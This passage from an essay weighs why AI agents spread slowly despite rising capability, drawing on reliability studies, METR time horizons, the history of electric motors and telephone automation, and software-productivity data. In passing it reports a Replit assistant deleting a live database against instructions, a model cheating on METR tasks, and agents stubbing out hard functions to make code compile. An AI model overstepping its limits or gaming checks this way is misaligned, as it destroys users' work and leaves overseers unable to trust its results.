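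The small gains may partly reflect how the team measured consistency. For each task, they computed it as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, so a task that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. An agent that goes from never solving a problem to solving it four times in five drops from 1 to 0.36, though customers would prefer the newer version. Reliability scores can therefore stay nearly flat even if agents fail much less often than they used to. The study supports the narrower claim that agents have become more capable much faster than they have become predictable. The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each.

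Averages also hide how bad the failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. The Princeton team gives the example of an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They keep safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does terrible damage the other 1% would have an excellent average. In their tests, the newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

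### How long a task agents can finish

METR measures capability and reliability on one scale. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, and times them. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating their success rate to the time a person needs. An agent's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. Both horizons are measured in human working time, not in how long the agent runs.

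Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online reference page, gives these figures from METR's data file as of early October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
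| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The tasks that agents can complete with 80% reliability are between a quarter and a tenth as long as those they can complete with 50% reliability. METR estimates that these task lengths, which it calls horizons, double about every 129 days. At that pace, agents reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length roughly nine to fourteen months after they reach 50%. The two horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects the same of horizons at higher levels of reliability, which implies that the delay before agents become dependable is fixed.

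But 80% is far below 99%, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. Extending the fitted curves to 99% gives a horizon of four minutes or less for every model in the table, but the curves are least trustworthy there. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. Fithian found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so the smooth curve that METR assumes doesn't hold in that range.

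The longest time horizon estimates are also uncertain. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and the estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a plausible range of five to 61 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks, and its horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure or more than 270 if it counts as success. The growth rate seems more robust. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR handles human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3.

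METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work, since each has a clear goal and an automatic test of success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts that extend benchmark trends with data from messier work, OpenAI's and Google's use of agents in their own research. The extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. By Naam's ratios, the companies' data gave about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam considers the objection that some of the tasks researchers give agents may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the companies' figures.

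Half of that comparison comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Citing it, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Together with Naam's 12 minutes, this means that agents at OpenAI do nearly half of the long tasks and still fail more than a fifth of quite short ones, so length alone is a poor guide to which tasks they will fail.

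In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on checkable tasks remained exponential, but that METR's staff judged none of the new evaluations designed by models to be useful. Greater reliability would not obviously fix that, because an agent that never produces a useful design seems to lack something other than consistency, perhaps the unwritten judgement that Polanyi described.

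### People make mistakes too

It is reasonable to object that a machine shouldn't need 99.9% reliability when nobody demands that of an insurance adjuster. In the MYCIN trial, outside specialists accepted only 55.5% of the prescriptions by Stanford's own faculty. If two adjusters would agree on only 94% of claims, the insurer's system already does as well as a colleague. Skilled professionals also failed some of METR's tasks, and the AI time horizons rose by 28–47% when ErnestScribbler accounted for those failures.

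The human standard can be very high, though. Patel puts a human driver's rate at one mistake every 400,000 miles, or about seven years, which is more than five nines of reliability per mile. Agents also work faster than people, so he and Karpathy agreed that a coding agent that made one catastrophic mistake per seven years' worth of human output would make them much more often than every seven years.

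Human errors are also easier to contain. If one adjuster out of twenty misunderstands new policy wording, the other nineteen get it right, and someone may notice the discrepancy. If a single AI system handles all the claims and misunderstands the wording, it will get every affected claim wrong until someone catches the mistake. An adjuster who doesn't know how to handle a claim can also usually tell, and will ask for help. And firms have had a long time to develop safeguards against people's mistakes, such as second signatures, spending limits and audits.

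Even so, allowing for human error considerably lowers the accuracy the insurer's system needs. The 1.3% limit on the unchecked system's failures assumed that adjusters never made a $400 error themselves. If they make one on 3% of claims, the system can fail on up to 4.3% and still break even, so the accuracy it needs falls from 98.7% to 95.7%. To use that lower threshold, the insurer has to know its adjusters' error rate, which it can't get from its archive because the archive holds only one decision per claim. It would have to give the same few hundred claims to two adjusters separately and have a third person settle the disagreements.

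## The view that organisations set the pace

If the insurer runs that comparison and finds that the system makes fewer mistakes than its adjusters, it still has to decide who signs a refusal, how a customer appeals, what work the adjusters will do, and whether the regulator will accept a decision that no person has read. Some economists and historians think this kind of work usually takes longer than inventing the technology. In their view, even a capable and reliable system spreads only as fast as firms, rules and habits change.

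### Electric motors in old factories

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, gave this view its best-known example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists at the time could not understand why computers had done so little for productivity. David pointed out that electricity had looked just as disappointing in 1900, about twenty years after Edison's first generating stations. According to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), only 3% of American homes had electric light by then, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share of factory power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

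The design of steam-powered factories helps explain the delay. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes a single engine turning iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, a whole room stopped work. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if this meant moving material back and forth across the building.

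At first, owners replaced only the engine. In the 1890s a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, began to draw electricity from a dam upriver, and one motor in its basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually put one on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive. This made the shafts unnecessary, so engineers could place machines in the order of the work, on one storey, in a lighter building whose walls no longer had to support the shafting. They could also alter one department without shutting down the others.

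These gains came mostly from new buildings, and David blamed the delay largely on the cost of replacing steam-powered plants that were "still serviceable". Architects and engineers also had to work out new layouts for many kinds of factory, and few had any experience of them. When investment picked up in the 1920s, manufacturing productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) grew by more than 5% a year, after three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

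The delay had other causes besides organisation. In the early 1890s steam was still cheaper than electricity for plants that used a lot of power, and regional utilities' rates fell substantially only after about 1914. David and Wright also give weight to the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to general prices, than ten years earlier. Factory owners in the 1920s therefore had cheaper power and more expensive labour as well as better layouts.

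### Ninety years to replace the telephone operators

Telephone companies took even longer to automate. In 1889 Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented a machine that connected calls without an operator. According to the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, he offered it to the Bell System, the group of telephone companies that AT&T controlled, and got no reply. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Machines took over from the last operators in 1978, on an island off California.

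Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, went through AT&T's records to find out what held back automation there. The company had plenty of money, made its own equipment, and had a great deal to gain. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half its workers were operators. Its engineers expected machines to cut the number of operators it needed by 70–80%.

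But besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets, looked up numbers, and helped callers who had trouble with the line. Once a machine ran the switchboard, AT&T had to find another way to do each of these jobs. It also needed new telephones, new directories and sometimes new buildings. Callers in big cities had asked for an exchange by name, which nobody could dial until AT&T put letters beside the numbers. The company used newspaper announcements, demonstrations and short films in cinemas to teach the public to dial, and some customers resented having to dial for themselves.

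Organisational delay does not explain all of the ninety years. When AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s, it found no real savings and no better service, and the machines took roughly another decade to match operators on speed and errors. Reliability therefore explains much of the period before 1919 at least as well. After that, the economics of small exchanges slowed automation. An exchange with 45,000 subscribers had to be able to make more than a billion different connections, which was very hard for operators to manage. A village exchange did not have this problem, so AT&T gained little by automating it until the equipment improved or the village grew.

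Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that a task is hard to automate when many other tasks depend on it. Some technologies require few other changes and spread quickly. Doctors could prescribe antibiotics without reorganising their practices, and farmers could plant hybrid corn much as they had planted the old kind. An insurer can likewise use AI to read claims with few other changes if an adjuster still approves each one, but dropping that approval would put it in a position closer to AT&T's.

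### Why the gains come late

Complementary investment, the spending and effort a firm must put in before it benefits from a technology, can make a useful technology look useless for years. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained how in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm of 100 people sells $10 million of services a year, and for one year it has ten of them redesign its work around a new system. Sales fall to $9 million on the same payroll, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten have improved procedures and trained colleagues. This work is valuable, but the firm doesn't sell it and statisticians don't count it as output.

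If the same 100 people can later sell $12 million a year, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point. That overstates the improvement, because the statistics left out the investment behind it. On a graph, the dip and rise form a J. The three economists estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed, after counting the unmeasured investment that went with computer hardware and software.

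There is some evidence that productivity dips when firms adopt AI, including research on US census data, cited by Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, that found a 2% loss after adoption. But a firm that buys something useless also loses money at first, so a dip doesn't prove that a rise will follow. Zeng and colleagues' own results also suggest that gains don't depend only on the individual firm. They studied listed Chinese companies from 2016 to 2022, and used patents to measure how far each technical field had combined with AI. Companies gained from their AI capabilities mainly in fields that had combined extensively with AI, and progress in the field as a whole mattered more than a firm's own change of direction. A firm could therefore reorganise well and still gain little because its field wasn't ready.

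Another reason for small early gains is that a job's tasks depend on one another. Michael Kremer described this in his *O-ring* model (1993), which he named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, output is the product of the qualities of all the tasks:

*Y* = *q₁* × *q₂* × … × *qₙ*

where each quality runs from 0 to 1. The arithmetic is the same as for an agent that has to get every step right, but here it describes a whole job or firm. If four tasks each have a quality of 0.9, output is 0.66. A perfect machine for one of them raises output to only 0.73. It also makes the remaining tasks more valuable. Perfecting a second task would have added 0.073 before, and now adds 0.081, so the firm has more reason to spend money on the tasks the machine can't do.

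*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this model to automation and adds that a worker who hands over one task has more time for the others. Suppose an adjuster splits an eight-hour day equally between reading claims, inspecting houses, negotiating with builders and writing to customers, and that the quality of each task is proportional to the time she spends on it. If a machine takes over the reading, she can spend a third more time on each of the other three tasks, and the product of their qualities rises to 2.37 times its previous level. Her total output therefore increases as long as the machine reads claims more than about 42% as well as she did.

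The standard rises as she concentrates on fewer tasks. The machine has to do a second task 59% as well as she originally did to be worth using, and a third task 100% as well. It would have to do the last one four times as well, because by then she would spend the whole day on it. Few people negotiate four times as well when they have four times as long, but a weaker link between time and quality would change these numbers without affecting their order.

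In Gans and Goldfarb's model, partial automation can raise workers' income because the tasks they keep become worth more. Firms may have to automate several tasks together for automation to be profitable, so adoption can come in jumps even when the machines improve smoothly. The model also implies that popular estimates of how many jobs AI threatens, which add up the tasks it could do in each job, will be too high if the tasks depend on one another. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model of work as a sequence of steps, and its data show that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. These arguments all assume that people keep some of the tasks, and they lose their force if AI can do the whole job.

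### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers who tested the reliability of agents, based a general forecast on this kind of history. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguished between the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the spread of those products through the economy. Methods can improve within months, but product developers have to learn what practitioners know and where their systems fail, and then organisations and laws have to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected AI to transform the economy over decades, and to spread most slowly where mistakes can kill people. By "normal" they meant that AI belongs in the same class as transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet.

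They have since clarified the thesis and limited its scope. In a guide to the essay in September 2025, they stressed that a normal technology can still have large and unpredictable effects. That November, they published a statement of common ground with members of the group behind *AI 2027*, who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do everything people can. They also agreed that such a system would *not* be normal if it were built and put into use soon. This is a substantial concession, because the history of motors and switchboards may be a good guide to how today's AI will spread, but it can't be used to predict how long AI will stay short of strong AGI.

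### Twice the code, but not twice the reviewers

Software is a good place to test the organisational view because AI can clearly write code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of merged *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes accepted into the company's product. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The study uses records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

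The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The announcement made little difference. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and then rose further with use. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers attributed a gain of about 1.5 times to a developer's own use of AI. Heavy users gained about threefold and light users gained nothing.

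As with electric motors, the gains depended on what was already in place. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories the company had created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Age may not fully explain the difference, because the newer repositories also use more modern programming languages.

The extra code then had to get through review. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. It coped mostly by having AI review code as well. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote comments fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Engineers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That measure wouldn't reveal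 slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands.

These results give the organisational view only partial support. Work did pile up at the stage that people still controlled, and the gains took months of practice. But these changes happened within ten months, including the company's reorganisation of its reviewing, whereas electric motors took 36 years from their first use in factories to supply half the power there. Better models may also explain the timing. The share of pull requests written by AI rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from that of practice, because everybody could use the new models at the same time and few developers were still working without AI. They regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, since few companies are so well placed to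 benefit.

A larger study asked whether more code leads to more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier. The increases shrink at each stage towards a finished product:

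| Stage | Output after adopting autocomplete and agents (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. From this pattern, the researchers estimated an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, which means that more of one does little to make up for less of the other. In a simple case where writing and reviewing count equally, doubling the code with the same amount of reviewing would raise output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

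Even the extra releases may not have reached many users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise. Either the additional apps were poor, or people had not yet found them. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, which can be valuable with only a few dozen users.

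Demirer blames ways of working that date from before AI. As Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), he advises firms to make teams smaller and move people towards the later stages, such as merging and releasing code. Patel could argue from the same figures that people would not be holding up the later stages if AI could test a product, polish it and judge what customers want as well as it writes code. Demirer and colleagues accept that better models might need less review or take over more of the later work. Their 30% figure therefore measures a bottleneck in early 2026, but does not show whether new routines or better models will remove it.

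### How many firms use AI

Most firms did not yet use AI in 2025, according to official surveys. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used it that year, up from 13.5% in 2024 and 8% in 2023. The US Census Bureau's regular survey put the share of American firms at about 10% in autumn 2025. The figure rose to about 17% when the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, rather than only in producing goods and services.

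Consultants' surveys give much higher numbers. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026), in *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations*, cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 88% of organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, but add that most of these firms were still running pilots. An organisation may count as a user if just one team uses a chatbot. McKinsey also found that nearly 90% of companies had invested in AI but fewer than 40% reported measurable gains.

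*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project, gave a far gloomier figure, with 95% of organisations getting no return from generative AI. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers at conferences, and read about some 300 publicly announced AI projects. They counted a project as a success only if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

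This is weak evidence that AI projects fail. The 5% that succeeded had a specialised AI tool in production. But only 60% of organisations had considered such a tool and only 20% had piloted one, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. Most of the other 95% had never run one. If the 5% describes the organisations in the interviews, it amounts to two or three of them. General chatbots were more widely deployed, by about 40% of organisations. The researchers also looked for returns within about six months of a pilot, when the J-curve predicts a loss. NANDA develops technology for connecting AI agents, so it had an interest in the report's conclusion that firms needed more adaptive systems.

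Even by the cautious official figures, AI is spreading much faster than motors or dial telephones did. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell cite Microsoft's finding that Americans have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. One reason is that a firm can start with a subscription on computers it already owns, whereas a mill owner had to buy motors and, for the full benefit, a new mill. The firm also gets a better model every few months without replacing anything.

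Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such comparisons count how many people have tried AI, not how much they use it. In a 2024 survey they cite, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. Their reply was stronger in 2024 than it is now. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, less than a year after the chief technology officer's email. Few other industries can move that fast. Engineers can usually undo a bad code change within hours, but the insurer can't so easily take back a refusal once a family has paid for its own ceiling, and its regulator may insist that a person read every refusal.

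## The view that general AI models will absorb expert knowledge

Some AI researchers accept that the first three explanations were true in the past but expect them to matter much less from now on. They think general models will learn expert knowledge faster than anyone can write it down, and that the other delays will then shrink too. A model that can test and correct its own work needs fewer years of engineering to become dependable, and a firm has less to reorganise if the model can do most of a job instead of one step in it.

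### The bitter lesson

Arguments for this view usually start from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Sutton concluded from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He wrote that researchers kept building their own understanding of a field into their programs. They enjoyed doing this and it helped at first, but progress then stalled until somebody overtook them with a simpler method and far more computing power. The methods that kept improving with more computing power were search, which means trying out many possibilities, and learning.

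He gave four examples. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching about 200 million positions a second. Researchers who had tried to program the way strong players understand chess complained that brute force was not how people played. The same thing happened in Go some 20 years later, when search and learning from self-play made the hand-coded knowledge of earlier programs useless. In speech recognition, some entrants to a 1970s competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, built systems using knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Those systems lost to statistical methods that used less knowledge of speech and more computation. In computer vision, hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes gave way to neural networks that learned which features to detect.

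Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan projects as if it won't. If the cost of a calculation halves every two years, and expert rules improve a program as much as ten times the computing would, cheaper computing matches that improvement in less than seven years. After 20 years, the same money buys about 1,000 times as much computing. The rules also need maintenance in the meantime, as DEC found with XCON.

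### Learning what experts can't explain

A program can acquire a skill that nobody can describe if it can learn from outcomes. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go from the rules alone, starting with random moves. It searched ahead before each move, and after each game, training adjusted its neural network to favour the moves the search had preferred and to predict the winner better from each position. After three days and nearly five million games, it won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A Go master may call a group of stones "heavy" and struggle to define the word, but AlphaGo Zero needed no definition because it could learn from game results that such positions led to more losses.

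Programs can also learn from records. Suppose the insurer has 100,000 old claims, 2,000 of which turned out to be fraudulent. In 500 claims, a builder less than a year in business sent an invoice for a round sum, and 150 of those were frauds. A model trained on these claims will estimate about a 30% chance of fraud when it sees that pattern, compared with 2% for claims in general, even if no adjuster ever noticed it. The adjuster's feeling that something is slightly wrong may rest on similar cues.

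If the insurer trains the model on its adjusters' decisions instead, the model will learn their mistakes along with their skill. Training on the outcomes of claims can make it better than the adjusters, but only if the insurer recorded those outcomes, and its records will show any undiscovered fraud as an honest claim.

Patel objected that most jobs consist of small tasks that don't justify their own training run, like recognising macrophages on one laboratory's slides. General models weaken this objection because a model already trained on a very wide range of text and images may need only instructions and a few examples for each new task. The cost of training it is spread over millions of tasks.

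Sutton himself told Patel in September 2025 that large language models imitate what people have written instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, and that he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. AI companies have since moved some way towards his position by adding a lot of reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks that a computer can mark.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

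Programmers have long considered it a bad idea to rewrite a large, working program in another language. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years because other engineers keep adding features to the old version. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite Bun, his program for running JavaScript, in 11 days. He moved its 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically.

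Sumner (2026) describes the process in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in the new code, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy translated the code, two looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the changed code without the translating copy's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. Once every file existed in Rust, the compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) listed about 16,000 errors, which the copies worked through. Finally they ran Bun's own tests, which make more than a million checks. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

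The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, and that in practice nobody would have done it. The new version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since repaired. Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found signs of it in his own copy.

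Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he had a reason to show the model at its best. But the newsletter Engineer's Codex reported a similar case at GitHub in November 2026. One engineer, supported by a team, led a rebuild of the software underlying the company's Copilot agent. The rebuild took three and a half months, produced over 800,000 lines of Rust, and cost about $120,000 in AI use. He thought a full team would previously have needed one or two years.

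These rewrites are stronger evidence about skilled labour than about expert knowledge. Bun's engineers had already decided what the program should do in every situation, and the old code and its tests recorded those decisions exactly, which few trades can match. Sumner's judgement also mattered where the tests were no help. Some agents, when asked to make the code compile, replaced the difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner noticed and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

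### Choosing which experiment to run

Translating code is very different from using the unwritten judgement that Polanyi and Collins described. Researchers call their own version of this judgement "taste", a sense of which problems and experiments are worth the time. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure the part of taste used in designing experiments and interpreting the results.

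The test uses eight newly written problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test proposes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one for every contestant, writes and runs the code and reports the score, and the model then decides what to try next. Each attempt has 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for training AI. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, after several hours of paid reading. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

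Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best expert attempt at each problem. If the expert needed 20 chip-hours to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model's *compute multiplier* was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. Jaffe and Sherburn think AI companies may not yet be training for this skill directly. If so, the models picked it up as a by-product of general training, as the absorption view predicts.

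Two other results qualify this one. The quality of the models' final answers, regardless of how much computing they used, has improved steadily, with no recent acceleration. The best human researchers first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. Statistics textbooks teach this precaution, so the model's problem was not a lack of knowledge.

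Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality. Most tuned or combined published methods, and none contained an invented component. The experts' submissions contained none either. Forty chip-hours may be too little for anyone to invent something, in which case the test would not show whether models can.

### How fast, and how soon in ordinary firms

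If AI speeds up AI research, the remaining gaps in expertise should close faster than past trends suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up this research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI. They saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

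The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and it falls to 1.4 when the researchers include other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, still thinks Anthropic has passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Cotra (2026) adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The history of motors and switchboards would then be a poor guide, as Narayanan and Kapoor conceded it would be if somebody built strong AGI soon.

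Even people who expect general models to absorb expert knowledge allow for some delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that he saw both the capabilities of models and their spread through the economy growing on fast exponential curves, with the spread slightly behind. He rejected Patel's view that slow diffusion is just an excuse. Even if its leaders are enthusiastic, a large company has to put a new tool through legal and security reviews and then teach thousands of people to use it, while a start-up can begin at once. Anthropic's revenue still grew about tenfold in 2024 and again in 2025, to an annual rate of $9–10 billion.

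Amodei sells AI models, so his optimism about demand is unsurprising. His caution carries more weight because it affects what his company spends. He said that Anthropic could not buy computing power on the assumption that adoption would be instant, because misjudging the date by a year could bankrupt it. The revenue figures also come largely from programming, where firms have adopted AI fastest, so they may not represent other occupations.

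### Work that nobody can check cheaply

In all the quickest successes, a computer could easily check the result. Bun had its tests, a game of Go has a winner, and, as Williams reported, mathematicians used checking programs to confirm every step of the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Easy checking gives a model outcomes to learn from during training, and it lets an agent catch a mistake and try again during use.

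If an automatic test takes one second, a single computer can mark a million attempts by an AI model in under 12 days. If a claims expert paid $100 an hour takes ten minutes over each attempt, marking a million would cost about $17 million and take one person about 80 working years. If the only real test is whether a customer sues two years later, spending more money does little to get the results sooner.

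The weakest recent results come from work of this sort. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in the November tests, where METR's staff also found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Agreement is an imperfect standard because a model could disagree with the experts and be right, but nobody has outcome data that would show which proposals were better.

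One reply is that models can build their own checks. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the score on four of their problems. Both models they tried made their own test sets, and the models' compute multipliers fell by roughly half. With a multiplier that doubles every three months, that is a setback of about three months. The sample is too small to be sure of the size of the drop, though. The models were also guessing at a score that existed, whereas a film editor may not have a definite target.

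Another reply is that skill learned on checkable work carries over to work that is hard to check. Amodei thinks this is already happening to a substantial degree, although he told Patel that his one remaining doubt about the long run was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the researchers was more sceptical, saying that models would probably be much stronger already if training on one hard-to-check benchmark transferred very well. Both could be right if the skill carries over slowly. METR's estimate that AI's pace of improvement has doubled doesn't settle this because it covers well-defined tasks, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives a similar warning about its own evidence of faster progress.

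### Who chose the goal

Sutton's examples contain more human expertise than his summary suggests. Deep Blue's designers gave it about 8,000 chess features for judging a position, and a grandmaster helped to tune them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that image-recognition networks worked because people had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, and that people had also collected the images and chosen the networks' structure. In his view, human ingenuity had moved to another part of the work.

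Amodei concedes part of this in his own 2017 version of the bitter lesson. His short list of what matters includes computing power, the quality and breadth of the data, and an objective that training can keep pursuing. Somebody has to supply the data and the objective. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and wrote the scoring rules for TasteVal, so it does not test what may be the hardest part of research taste, finding a problem worth solving.

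Defenders of Sutton's lesson can answer that setting a goal takes far less expertise than writing out how to reach it. XCON's rules needed constant revision, but once Jaffe and Sherburn had designed a TasteVal problem, which took them an average of 30 hours, any number of models could attempt it. Sutton also objected to filling machines with conclusions people had already reached, not to people designing the methods by which machines learn.

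This view seems right about how much expertise is needed but less convincing about how much it matters. The insurer may need only a few days of a claims manager's time to say whether a slow correct payment is better than a quick wrong one, but without that guidance a very capable model could learn to pursue the wrong goal. Models will need less of this help if they learn to ask such questions and judge the answers themselves, but the tests of open-ended judgement suggest they had not learned to do so by late 2026.

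### Four questions

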